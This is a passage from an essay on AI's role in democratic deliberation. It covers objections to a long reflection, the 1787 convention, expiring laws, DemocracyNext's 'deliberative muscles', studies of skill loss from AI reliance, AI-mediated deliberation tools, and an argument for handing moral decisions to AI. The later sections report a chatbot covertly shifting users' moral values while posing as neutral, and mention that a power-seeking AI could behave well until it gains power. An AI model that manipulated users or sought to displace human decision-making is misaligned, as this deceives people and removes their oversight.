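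Christiano's forecasts are one well-informed person's judgement, and he gave no figure for the three-year risk. But if they are even roughly right, the trustworthy guard may not exist by the time people need it, and stopping part of the competition looks more attractive than it did in 2021. Christiano now argues that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

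### Objections to a long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) attacked the whole plan in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. His argument, quoted in a forum discussion titled *robin hanson on the long reflection*, is that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices, each harmless, add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. No one voted to build cities around the car, for instance, but rebuilding them would take generations. Preventing such change for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination between governments than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would amount to world government. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. If AI were banned, this government would have to enforce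 that ban too.

Some participants answered that the reflection need only prevent changes that are irreversible even in principle. Another replied that with enough effort almost anything short of extinction is reversible, so this rule would prevent very little. It may be better to name the specific steps that are forbidden. MacAskill, for example, suggests that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such laws would not affect cities, medicine or fashion, and governments could enforce them by monitoring a small number of launch sites.

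A technology that people badly want for themselves would be harder to hold back. One participant imagined scientists learning to stop biological ageing within a century. Governments would then have to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding any treatment that let people live past 120. The ban might have to last thousands of years, until humanity had decided whether it wanted an ageless society. AI is similarly hard to hold back because it is useful to almost everyone long before it is dangerous. Another participant thought a moratorium on the most powerful AI, lasting some decades, was conceivable if a catastrophe had already frightened the American and Chinese governments.

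Hanson's defenders and critics also want different futures. In *The Age of Em* he described an economy run by copies of human minds on computers, and his critics see that prospect as a reason to reflect first. Hanson replied that such a world would probably contain more of what he values than ours does. He would prefer it, even unconstrained, to a reflection that never ended. Someone who shares his attitude to change would gain little from preserving today's values while philosophers examine them.

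Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a different criticism. Gloor argues that a future in which thoughtful, modest people take their time over moral questions will already have escaped most of the ways things could go wrong. The worst outcomes are likely to come from accidents that deprive such people of control, so Gloor doubts that the prospect of wise descendants is a strong reason to leave moral questions to them. Gloor grants that keeping options open has some value, but the objection suggests that the years before the reflection matter more than its design. *the long reflection as the great stagnation* instead raises the worry that restricting physical progress during the reflection could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This resembles Dai's point about competition, since in both cases people reason better when their beliefs are tested against the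 world.

### The closed convention of 1787

A constitutional convention is much easier to shield than long-term reflection. It has a list of members, usually meets in one building and finishes within months or a few years, so protecting it requires neither a world government nor a superhuman guard. The best-known example of a shielded convention is the one that drafted the United States Constitution in Philadelphia between May and September 1787. The delegates agreed at the start that no one could publish or pass on anything said in the chamber without permission. They also rejected a rule that would have let any member demand a record of how individuals voted, because a record would make it harder for them to change their minds. James Madison said decades later that the convention would never have agreed on a constitution if it had debated in public, because men who had openly taken a position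 would have felt bound to stick to it.

The political theorist Jon Elster compared the Philadelphia convention, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791, which debated in front of noisy public galleries. He argued that delegates behind closed doors can try out ideas and abandon them, but can also trade favours for the interests they represent. In public they have to appeal to the common good, and they may end up constrained by principles they adopted only for show, an effect Elster called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". But publicity also encourages speeches to the gallery and makes it embarrassing to back down. Elster favoured doing some work in closed committees and some in open session.

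The Philadelphia rule kept the debates from leaving the room, but a ban on AI mainly restricts what delegates can bring in. The delegates in Philadelphia could read whatever they liked, and Madison had prepared by studying the failures of ancient and modern confederacies, partly from books that Thomas Jefferson sent him from Paris. Today, a delegate who pasted the day's debate into a commercial chatbot would break the Philadelphia rule by passing it to an outside company. A convention could therefore exclude the most popular AI services by insisting on confidentiality, but it would need a further argument to exclude a model running on its own computers.

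The case for keeping AI out of a constitutional convention would have to rest on its influence over the delegates. A delegate who tests half-formed views on a chatbot gets some of the freedom that closed doors provided in 1787, since she can change her mind without being held to an earlier opinion. But a shared chatbot could lead most delegates into the same error, as it could in a citizens' assembly, and the error would be harder to correct in a constitution. Refusing AI altogether would also have a drawback. MacAskill suggests that the designers of new institutions could use realistic simulations to compare decision-making procedures before choosing one. A convention without AI would have to pick its voting system by argument and precedent, as the delegates did in 1787.

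Secrecy did not help the people whom the convention left out. No enslaved person was there to object when the delegates settled a dispute between the states by protecting the import of enslaved people until 1808 and barring any amendment to that protection before then. Shielding a group from outside pressure also shields it from outside criticism, and a ban on AI has the same drawback if AI would have supplied that criticism. The delegates' draft did at least go to the states for public debate and ratification. A modern convention could similarly write its draft without AI and then let everyone use AI to look for faults in it.

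MacAskill also points out that constitutional decisions might not be recognized as such. If a single company or government project built superintelligence, that project could gradually become something like a world government. The people running it would have to decide whom the system obeys and what to do when its written principles are unclear. They would probably be surrounded by AI, and a rule that kept AI out of constitutional conventions would not apply to them.

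### Laws that expire

Making choices about AI temporary can reduce the harm from mistaken ones. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless the authorities renew them. He cites Jefferson, who wrote to Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson took the number from mortality tables, which showed that about half of the adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later. A new majority would then be living under rules it had never approved.

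If a constitutional clause expires, its supporters must win a vote to keep it, whereas otherwise its opponents must win one to remove it. Suppose a convention relies on an AI summary of public submissions, and researchers later find that the summary consistently neglected tenants. If amending the constitution takes two thirds of the legislature, landlords' allies can preserve the resulting clause with just over a third of the votes. If the clause expires and renewal takes a simple majority, they need more than half. Likewise, if a ban on AI expires, delegates who adopted it because the models of 2026 flattered their users would not bind their successors to it once the models had improved.

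Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founding countries signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. People who disagree about using AI in a convention might accept a ten-year rule that they would reject if it were permanent.

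Twenty years may be far too long if Christiano's forecasts are right. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, so that its term would shorten as AI progress sped up. Madison, replying to Jefferson, objected more generally that laws that keep expiring unsettle property and stir up factions, and that a government people have to keep renewing never acquires the respect that comes with age. Each side would also spend the final years of the term gathering strength for the renegotiation, which would bring back the competition that Christiano wanted to keep away from deliberation. Expiry does not help with irreversible physical steps, such as launching ships to other stars. And if citizens have spent the term taking advice from the AI system whose role is up for renewal, their vote may be poor evidence that the original choice was right.

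## The case for allowing AI in some tasks and not in others

People who rely on an AI adviser for years may lose the ability to tell whether its advice is good. Chwalisz and colleagues start from a similar worry in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (DemocracyNext, July 2026), the fullest statement of partial exclusion. They value an assembly both for its recommendations and for the practice it gives members in weighing evidence and listening to people they disagree with. So they ask whether each AI tool leaves members more or less able to deliberate.

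The paper's extreme example is Artificial Societies, a platform that builds a synthetic population from behavioural data and uses it to predict what a real public would think. Even if the predictions were accurate, no citizen would have learned anything or listened to anyone. According to the paper, using software to schedule the meetings does almost no harm. Most of the paper is about uses that are harder to classify.

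### Krakauer's test

Chwalisz and colleagues take their main distinction from *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (Nautilus, 2016) by David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute. Krakauer calls a tool for thinking complementary if it trains the people who use it. After enough practice with an abacus, for example, people can picture the beads and calculate without them. He calls tools like satellite navigation competitive, because a driver whose navigation fails may know the streets no better than before she bought it.

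Chwalisz and colleagues use a slightly different test, in which a tool is complementary if the underlying skill persists when someone takes the tool away, and competitive if the skill degrades. The two tests give different results for tools that leave a skill unchanged. Suppose a member follows a discussion in Portuguese through a translation app. Without the app, her Portuguese is no better than on the first day, so Krakauer would call the app competitive. But she can still listen and give reasons as well as before, so the app passes Chwalisz and colleagues' test. That seems right, since the assembly was not meant to teach Portuguese. But their test can be too lenient. A member who let a chatbot weigh all the evidence might be as good at weighing evidence afterwards as she was before, yet she would have missed the practice that the assembly was meant to give her.

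John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objected that tools lie on a spectrum. He thinks much better with a notepad and pen, and practice won't let him do without them, yet they don't do his thinking for him. He also noted that tools change which mental tasks people have to do. Someone with a to-do list no longer has to search her memory, but she has to write the list, keep it and remember to look at it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complained that writing would weaken memory, but hardly anyone now wishes that people had avoided writing for that reason.

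So the test is useful only once a commissioner has decided which skills are worth keeping. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that a tool can weaken one skill and open up another, as a calculator replaces mental arithmetic but makes harder mathematics possible. But they think organisers should be especially cautious in assemblies, because cultivating these skills is one purpose of assemblies.

### Three classes of automation and seven capacities

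Chwalisz and colleagues sort automation into three classes by how much it weakens members' skills. Transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling have almost no effect, because members would not have become better deliberators by doing them. A first-pass summary, or a shortened list of questions for an expert, replaces some work that members could have done, but they can check and change the result. That loss of practice may be acceptable when time is short or the group is large. The third class is self-defeating. Software that makes sense of the discussion, runs it, or spares members from facing one another removes the activity that made the event a deliberation.

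A tool might produce a measurably better recommendation that an assembly's members understand but could not have produced themselves. Chwalisz and colleagues don't think there is a single answer to whether the assembly should accept it.

The skills they want to protect are seven "deliberative muscles":

- self-reflection: examining one's own values and beliefs, with a readiness to change them
- reasoning: engaging critically with evidence and expertise
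- dialogue: listening, responding and giving reasons
- vulnerability: sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and feeling the weight of other people's experiences
- collaboration: moving from individual reasoning to a shared judgement
- imagination: picturing alternatives concretely enough to deliberate about them
- facilitation: guiding a small group so that everyone can contribute

The first task is self-reflection. Someone may feel strongly about wind farms without quite knowing why. A chatbot could guess her position from her age and postcode, but then she would skip the work of finding out what she thinks. Assembly members in Japan have instead used Cartographer, an app from the organisation Plural Reality, after hearing and questioning an expert. The app asks each member what she thinks and what she does not yet understand. The people at her table then review everyone's answers on a large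 screen before talking, which reduces the advantage of confident speakers. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the app's developers, admits that the order of the questions and the language of the summaries affect what people think. He calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that well-designed software can produce a coherent opinion that the user mistakes for her own.

The temptation to automate is greatest in collaboration. Sorting a weekend's ideas into themes takes facilitators and members many hours, and a language model can do it from the transcripts almost instantly. But one facilitator told DemocracyNext that the sorting "is the heart of the process", and others had noticed the group's energy drop when AI took it over. Chwalisz and colleagues would let AI write a first draft for members to revise. They also like an experimental display from the company Dembrane that joins arguments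 with similar meanings into a tree, with unusual arguments at the edges and those that combine several topics near the middle. Members explore the tree themselves instead of receiving a report. Jorim Theuns, one of the paper's four authors, runs Dembrane, so he has a stake in the recommendation, and the paper gives no evidence that groups who use the tree get better at sorting ideas.

AI can help least with vulnerability. Some online forums use it to soften harsh language before the other person reads it. That may prevent a fight, but it gives people no practice at hearing that someone is furious with them. A tool could instead point out that the group is about to agree without having answered a strong objection, but members would still have to face the person who objected. Chwalisz and colleagues draw here on Gillian Stamp's idea of felt accountability, the sense of depending on the people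 one works with. Suppose an assembly is choosing the route of a flood wall, and one member's house will be on the wrong side of it. The others have to tell her so and listen to her reply. Chwalisz and colleagues suspect that AI has no complementary use in this part of vulnerability.

The test also counts against some human help. A professional facilitator who does all the guiding leaves the group no better at running itself, so Chwalisz and colleagues want facilitators to withdraw gradually. They would accept software that privately tells a novice facilitator which participants have not yet spoken. They are much less keen on Stanford's online platform, which gives everyone in a small group equal speaking time and cuts them off when it runs out.

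### Evidence that reliance weakens skills

The best evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, which appeared in a sidebar and already had the solutions. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they had to do three more problems alone. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked unaided throughout.

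That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that filter by copying GPT-5's answers. In the second trial, they screened everyone on easy problems beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third trial used reading comprehension, which is closer to what members do with a briefing pack. People who had lost the AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% in the control group.

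How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61% of participants with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more diligent, although the groups had similar scores beforehand.

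Some of the loss may be missed practice rather than damage to a skill, since the control group had done all the earlier problems themselves. But the people who asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower than on their own pretest, while the control group barely changed. The whole session took about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately, so the trials cannot show whether the effect lasts. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's reliance on AI, reports a much longer study of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, study time on problems that AI could do fell sharply, and there was a lasting drop in performance on later supervised tests. The study did not use random assignment, so other changes during those years could have contributed.

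Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the electrical activity of 54 people's brains as they wrote essays over three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and the rest worked unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, none of its 18 members could quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 15 of the 18 people who used a search engine and 16 of the 18 who worked unaided. In the second session, when participants knew they would be asked for a quotation, 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users could give one correctly.

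In a fourth session, 18 people returned and switched conditions. Seven of the nine former ChatGPT users, now writing alone, quoted their essays correctly, compared with only one of the nine new ChatGPT users. The former users regained the ability to quote their work when they stopped using the tool, which by Krakauer's test is evidence against lasting harm. But their brain connectivity stayed below the peaks that the unaided group had reached with practice, which is less reassuring.

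Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that the original study needed about 159 participants. They also found that the study's discussion section reverses the quoting result from the fourth session. They argued that weaker connectivity does not necessarily mean less mental engagement. Kosmyna's team warns on the study's website that the findings may not apply to tasks other than essay-writing.

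Other studies rely largely on what people report about themselves. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of this use. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Participants also described spending less effort on doing tasks and more on checking the AI's work. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), based on surveys and interviews with 666 people, found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Liu and colleagues class both studies as correlational. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, which would produce the same pattern even if AI did no harm. Chwalisz and colleagues cite a different 2025 paper by Gerlich, an experiment on structured ways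 of prompting a chatbot.

Liu's trials, Kosmyna's small fourth session and the study of tutoring software all measured what people could do without AI. Lee and Gerlich relied on surveys, and none of these studies tested an assembly. A fraction problem has one right answer, but members choosing between a reservoir and water meters have to decide what matters to them. Liu's participants also knew that wrong answers would have no consequences for them, while assembly members may care a great deal about the result. A member who asks a chatbot for a verdict on Friday still has to defend it to seven other people on Saturday, practice that Liu's participants never got. The difference between asking for answers and asking for hints is the finding most likely to apply to assemblies. It supports letting members ask AI to explain the briefing pack but not to tell them what to conclude.

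### Using AI before the discussion

The work can also be divided by time, with AI helping people prepare for deliberation but taking no part in it. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a training tool of this kind. They had an AI interviewer talk to 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic applicants. A user of Agora writes a policy, and a language model predicts from the transcripts how strongly each interviewee would support it. The interviewees appear as avatars along a line from 0% to 100%. Clicking on an avatar plays a 60- to 90-second clip of the real person explaining their experiences and reasons. The user can then rewrite the policy and watch the avatars move.

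Ravi and colleagues tested Agora on 44 university students. Half got the full tool. The others saw how predicted support changed but could not find out who the interviewees were or why they disagreed. Students with the full tool rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for the others. Their policies also acknowledged opposing views more often, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their policies were not significantly more specific or better justified.

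Both groups ended with predicted support of about 70% to 75%. One student without the voices reached that level by trying to "convolute the statement", since vague wording offended fewer avatars. The tool's leaderboard encouraged this, as did the $50 bonus the researchers paid for the most popular proposals. The predictions are uncertain too. They matched the interviewees' stated positions on the two original policies 82% of the time, but nobody asked the interviewees about the students' rewritten versions.

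Because both groups used AI, the experiment tested the value of hearing people's reasons, which a booklet of recorded interviews might also provide. Ravi and colleagues also did not check whether the students deliberated better with real people afterwards. They describe Agora as preparation for face-to-face deliberation but leave that test to future work.

Limiting AI to the preparatory stage is a simple rule, since everyone knows when the discussion starts, and it leaves the discussion itself to humans. But members bring what they learned from the AI into the discussion. If Agora's model consistently underestimated how much rural interviewees disliked a proposal, its users would arrive believing they had found a compromise.

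### Where the categories blur

Some tasks that look clerical involve judgement. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of using AI to cut a long list of members' questions to a number that an expert can answer. Suppose 100 members write 250 questions about a proposed reservoir, and the software returns 20. Two members asked who would pay if the water company went bankrupt, and the software put their question under "costs". If the expert then talks about the price of concrete, the assembly may never discuss bankruptcy, even though no one decided it was unimportant.

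Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that the same tool can strengthen a skill in one setting and replace it in another. A tool that finds precedents from other countries may help members imagine more options, but if it returns three ready-made scenarios, they may just pick one. Members at a table who spend half an hour correcting an AI summary are still making sense of their own discussion, but they are no longer doing so if the chair reads out the same text late on Sunday afternoon and asks whether everyone is happy with it.

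A list of approved products would therefore not help a commissioner much. The rule has to cover what members do before and after the software runs. A commissioner also can't apply Krakauer's test directly, because it requires measuring people's skills after they have used the tool and then lost access to it. Chwalisz and colleagues concede that they had to reason about the likely effect of many tools, and they list ways of measuring the seven capacities as future work. A usable rule needs conditions that a facilitator can check on the day, such as that members wrote down their own ideas first and that they can change the software's output.

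### A draft rule for 100 people

Suppose a regional government convenes 100 residents to recommend how to deal with water shortages. They meet over six weekends at tables of about eight. A partial exclusion rule in the spirit of the DemocracyNext paper could read:

1. **Scope.** This rule binds members, facilitators, staff and expert witnesses from the first session until the assembly delivers its recommendations. It applies at home as well as in the room.
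2. **Access.** Anyone may use AI for transcription, captioning, translation or scheduling. Members who need AI because of a disability may use it at any stage for that purpose.
3. **Learning.** Members may ask AI to explain a term or passage in the briefing pack. They may not ask it which side has the better case or what the assembly should recommend. Staff may use AI to turn the pack into audio or video if a named expert checks the result.
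4. **Questions.** Staff may use AI to group members' questions but not to delete any. The full list stays on display, and each table may put one question of its own choice to the experts.
5. **Summaries.** Each table writes down its main points before seeing an AI summary. Members then correct the summary against their own list, and it goes no further until they approve it.
6. **Human work.** No one may use AI to moderate discussions, rewrite what members say, speak for absent people, rank options, or draft or vote on recommendations.
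7. **Disclosure and review.** Staff publish every organisational use of AI and name the person responsible for it. After the third weekend, members may change clauses 3 to 5 by a two-thirds vote.

A commissioner could adopt this, though some clauses are easier to apply than others. A facilitator can see whether a table wrote its own list before opening the summary, but not what members type at home, so clause 3 depends on their cooperation. It is also unclear which questions that clause allows. A member who asks why farmers oppose water meters wants an explanation, but the answer will contain the farmers' arguments and may make them sound better or worse than they are. The clause should probably allow the question, because forbidding it would leave members able to do little more than look up terms such as "aquifer".

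If each table needs 40 minutes to write its list and correct the summary, and does this twice a weekend, Clause 5 will take eight hours of each member's time over the six weekends. Organisers under pressure will want to skip the handwritten list, but without it members may simply tidy up the themes the software produced. Clause 6 is stricter than Chwalisz and colleagues might want, since it would forbid a tool that helped a member find words for an argument she had already worked out. But facilitators would not have to judge how much of the reasoning was hers.

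The organisers could also try to test whether the rule protects members' skills by giving AI summaries to half the tables and afterwards asking every member to analyse an unfamiliar dispute unaided. But one assembly is too small for this. The gap in Liu and colleagues' second trial was 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 400 people in each group, and an assembly of 100 would have only 50. Organisers would have to pool the results of at least eight assemblies that used the same rule and the same test, and probably more, because members who share a table influence one another.

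## The case for AI help throughout, and for handing reflection to AI

Supporters of wider AI use point out that an assembly of 100 residents leaves out nearly everyone else in the region, however carefully organisers limit AI, and that careful consultation takes a long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, critics thought that the rules for allocating them might be unfair to older patients and take too little account of medical urgency. Experts, patients and advocates took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to produce a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

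### Size, cost, eloquence and information

Several members of Tessler's team also built the Habermas Machine, so they are hardly neutral about AI mediation. The team organises its case around a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin, who holds that equal influence, wide participation and careful thought are hard to combine. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require careful thought. An online forum can be open and thoughtful, but organised groups may dominate it. An assembly gives its members equal standing and time to think, but very few people can take part.

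Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 people, according to Enríquez and colleagues. Trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants make larger ones expensive. Town halls are open to anyone, but they favour confident speakers with free evenings over shift workers, working parents and people who are not fluent in the language. Governments that invite written comments on a proposed regulation may get thousands, but the commenters rarely respond to one another.

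People also handle information badly. They run out of attention, look for facts that suit them, and are prone to correlation neglect, treating sources that share an origin as if they were independent. AI could make correlation neglect worse. If three neighbours tell a woman the same thing about a proposed incinerator, she may count three opinions even though all three asked the same chatbot.

### From one person to a thousand

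Enríquez and colleagues would use AI at three points. A language model would prompt people to reflect when they first meet a contentious question. As contributions came in, software would group and summarise them. During the discussion, software would also check for abuse, recommend comments and help give everyone a fair share of attention. The only added cost for each extra participant would be computing, and the price of computing for a task of a given quality has been falling about tenfold a year.

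Tessler and colleagues add an "expert on tap", which would answer factual questions from vetted material or the web, and a coach for people who find it hard to express themselves. Suppose a shift worker writes that the buses are useless. After two questions from the coach, she might write that the last bus leaves twenty minutes before her shift ends, which gives the other participants a specific problem to address.

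For groups too large for one conversation, they suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would look for common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in a cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their view had dropped out, which would be much harder if a model processed all 1,000 opinions at once.

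Working in stages can also distort the result. If each stage followed the majority, only 216 of the 1,000 people could settle the outcome, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine does not simply follow majorities, but a view shared by 100 residents could still disappear in the first round if they sat one to a table, whereas it would dominate ten tables if they sat together. Organisers would need to publish how they seated people, and a final vote by all 1,000 would catch the worst distortions.

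Most of the safeguards that Tessler and colleagues propose concern fairness inside the system. It should produce drafts that cover the range of opinion, predict every participant's ranking of them equally well, and combine the rankings by a known rule. Only the last is easy to inspect. The original system avoided exact duplicates but did nothing else to vary its drafts, and language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Participants could check the system's predictions about them and correct mistakes, and the system could ask for clarification when it was unsure. Its statements would remain proposals that people could reject. Someone who exaggerated her opposition might still shift the result in her favor, a problem the paper leaves to further research.

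Enríquez and colleagues offer four broader principles. AI should leave people free to choose without manipulation, encourage mutual respect, include everyone on equal terms, and support active citizenship without taking it over. They warn that user satisfaction is a poor sign of good deliberation, because people often prefer agreement to challenge. This is a problem for organisers who rely on a commercial chatbot, since its maker has good reason to keep users satisfied.

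### Finding out what one thinks

In 2024, Aoyama helped collect 30,000 opinions on urban policy in Tokyo. Many were too vague to negotiate over, such as "School lunches should be better". Writing as blu3mo in *People Don't Know What They Want*, he says he came to believe that scale was the wrong problem to focus on. He concluded that people often have a feeling about an issue before they have a position on it, and that most democratic procedures leave no time to get from one to the other.

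Cartographer, the tool his company built, takes people through this step on their phones. In Ota, a shrinking manufacturing town north of Tokyo, 20 residents answered about 15 questions each before meeting to discuss childcare support. Later questions depended on earlier answers. If someone supported free school lunches but worried about their quality, the tool might ask whether she would accept a small charge for better food, and then whether her real concern was that making lunches free had lowered the quality. She could arrive at the meeting suspecting that it had, aware that she wasn't sure, and willing to consider sharing the cost.

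At the meeting, a mother said firmly that the lunches had got worse. The facilitator asked whether that was a fact or an impression, and after a pause she said it was an impression. Aoyama thinks this exchange changed the meeting. The facilitator was human, but the survey had already shown that the group disagreed about quality, which may have helped him decide what to ask about.

Revel and Pénigaud propose a similar tool, the AI Reflector, for a much larger public. Each person would write freely about an issue while a language model asked about her reasons and offered facts, testimony or opposing arguments. A model would then summarise what everyone had written, including disagreements it could not reconcile. The writing step draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin's idea of "deliberation within", which means weighing other people's perspectives in one's own head. This step could help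 someone who would stay silent in a group of loud strangers. Revel and Pénigaud worry that users may give in to whatever objection the AI raises, and they suggest asking professional facilitators, who are practised at noticing pressure, to help study this in experiments.

The small-group experiment by Revel and her coauthors tested only the questioning step. In one conversation, which they published in part, a participant mildly supported making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, reasoning that people who want help from the government should be happy to contribute to society. The chatbot asked what someone would have to do in practice to stay eligible. The participant admitted to not knowing and to arguing in the abstract, and later remarked that health was the greatest source of wealth. The chatbot then asked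 how needing health to work fitted with the principle that people should contribute to receive help. After thinking about this, the participant found the problem somewhat circular, since nobody can work without health. In the group discussion afterwards, the same person said that the rule might unfairly hurt people too ill to work.

Nothing in this exchange looks like persuasion, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to take sides, praise or criticise the user, or invent objections just to be challenging. But the chatbot still chose which of the participant's remarks to contrast. It could instead have asked whether the Medicaid rule's exemption for people with certified disabilities or medical frailty went far enough. That question would have sounded just as neutral, and it might have left the participant more comfortable with the rule. It is somewhat reassuring that, across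 the experiment, the chatbot's users changed their opinions no more than other participants did.

A chatbot that asks questions isn't necessarily neutral. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers told a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while using questions and comparisons to shift people's moral ratings. Both this chatbot and the Medicaid chatbot received each user's starting rating. The difference between them was their instructions, which a user would not normally see.

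### Aoyama's warning

An earlier version of Aoyama's own tool talked with a user briefly and then drafted a proposal for her. Users loved it, but it risked the "ventriloquism" that Aoyama warns against, as quoted by Chwalisz and colleagues. A user who arrived with a feeling but no settled position has nothing to compare the draft with, so a fluent version of roughly what she felt will seem to be in her own words.

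Aoyama has two partial answers. His team designs the rules for generating questions so that outsiders can inspect them, and the tool no longer drafts anyone's final position, so participants have to write their own, even if they find it harder. He concedes that inspection can expose deliberate bias but not the accidental effects of question wording and order.

Organisers could test for some of those effects by randomly varying the order of the questions and comparing people who saw the cost question first with those who saw the quality question first. This wouldn't work with only twenty residents, but a consultation of several thousand would be large enough. Organisers could also ask people to restate their positions a week later without the tool. If many could no longer explain what they had written, the words had probably come from the tool.

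Facilitators, briefing packs and spouses also influence what people say, and the facilitator's question in Ota was itself a nudge. But they are less likely than a shared AI tool to push everyone in the same direction.

### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

Philosophers were discussing these choices before chatbots became widely used. *AI as IA* (2025) contrasts two proposals for a moral AI. In 2018, Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser that would work out what a person's stated values implied, using far more information than she could process. In 2020, Lara and Deckers preferred one that would question her as Socrates did and make her think harder. Suppose a man is deciding whether to move his mother into a nursing home, and he says he ranks her safety above her independence. The first system might tell him to move her. The second might ask whether his mother ranks them the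 same way.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) raises two objections to the first kind of adviser. It may become an echo chamber, so that someone who thought foreigners' interests counted for nothing would get efficient advice on ignoring them. It also leaves the user out of the reasoning, so she may act better without understanding any better. The alternative is to expose people to moral reasoning that is correct and convincing. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) likewise presents the Socratic role as a way for AI to speed up moral progress by helping people make better decisions themselves.

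But an AI system that could reliably recognise correct moral reasoning would understand ethics better than the people it was questioning, so it is unclear why it should only ask questions.

### The argument for handover

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger who wrote an essay on the subject as a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks AI should eventually decide. The essay separates this proposal, known as handover, from a second claim, that the AI systems in charge should be willing to change their values in response to argument. An AI that preserved the morality of the 2020s would also preserve its mistakes.

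The case for letting AI decide rests on virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims, whereas evolution did not shape people to be good, so AI might become far more compassionate and scrupulous than any human. Greater intelligence would help with problems such as dividing the resources of space or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilisations. Speed would matter because rapid technological change may require decisions faster than people can make them.

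The argument depends most on the AI's virtue, because people could take advice from a fast and intelligent AI and still make the decision themselves. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore good advice they don't like, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Most sentient creatures are wild animals, and people hardly think about their suffering. Like MacAskill, Bentham's Bulldog infers from the wrongs of past societies that ours is probably making serious moral errors. On this view, human-only reflection is dangerous because people with the same blind spots would confirm one another's mistakes. Giving them a veto over a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

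Handover would have to wait until six conditions were met:

- alignment: strong evidence that the systems are not concealing other motives
- philosophical aptitude: a real interest in moral truth, and sometimes views that people do not hold
- no lock-in: willingness to revise their values for good reasons
- coherence: stable preferences in the meantime
- intelligence: enough ability for the decisions in question
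- testing: success in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the major decisions in consultation with AI

An obvious objection to handing decisions to AI is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog answers that voters already leave most decisions to representatives and deny children the vote, and that democratic participation may be valuable only for the decisions it produces. If nearly all future minds are digital, keeping power in human hands could also disenfranchise far more beings than giving it to AI would. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system and let AI decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

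These comparisons leave out that representatives face re-election and that children grow up and get the vote. The argument from numbers works only if digital minds can be better or worse off, and nobody knows whether they can. If digital minds had votes, whoever could afford to run the most copies might win every election, so the essay's proposal to regulate the creation of new AI systems would be essential.

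People might also find the AI's conclusions alien or repellent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change greatly over long periods anyway unless someone locks them in, and no one would want to live by values that the ancient Egyptians had locked in. Without guidance, the values that spread best will tend to survive. People also have reason to want what they would want if they knew more, just as someone about to drink poison has a reason to stop even if she thinks it is water.

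The point about drift is less reassuring than it sounds, because people may care how values change as well as how much. A woman whose grandchildren give up her religion after years of arguing with her may be sad about it. If the government had taken them away and taught them something else, she would have a different sort of complaint.

### Checking the conditions without the AI's advice

People could check some of the six conditions unaided. For example, they could put the same dilemma to a system in twenty different wordings and compare the answers, or read the accounts of a company it had run. Alignment is harder to check, because a system that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it had power. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that researchers will learn to identify AI systems' motives by studying their inner workings, and adds that in 500 years people will either know whether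 they have solved alignment or be dead, though waiting to find out would give the answer too late.

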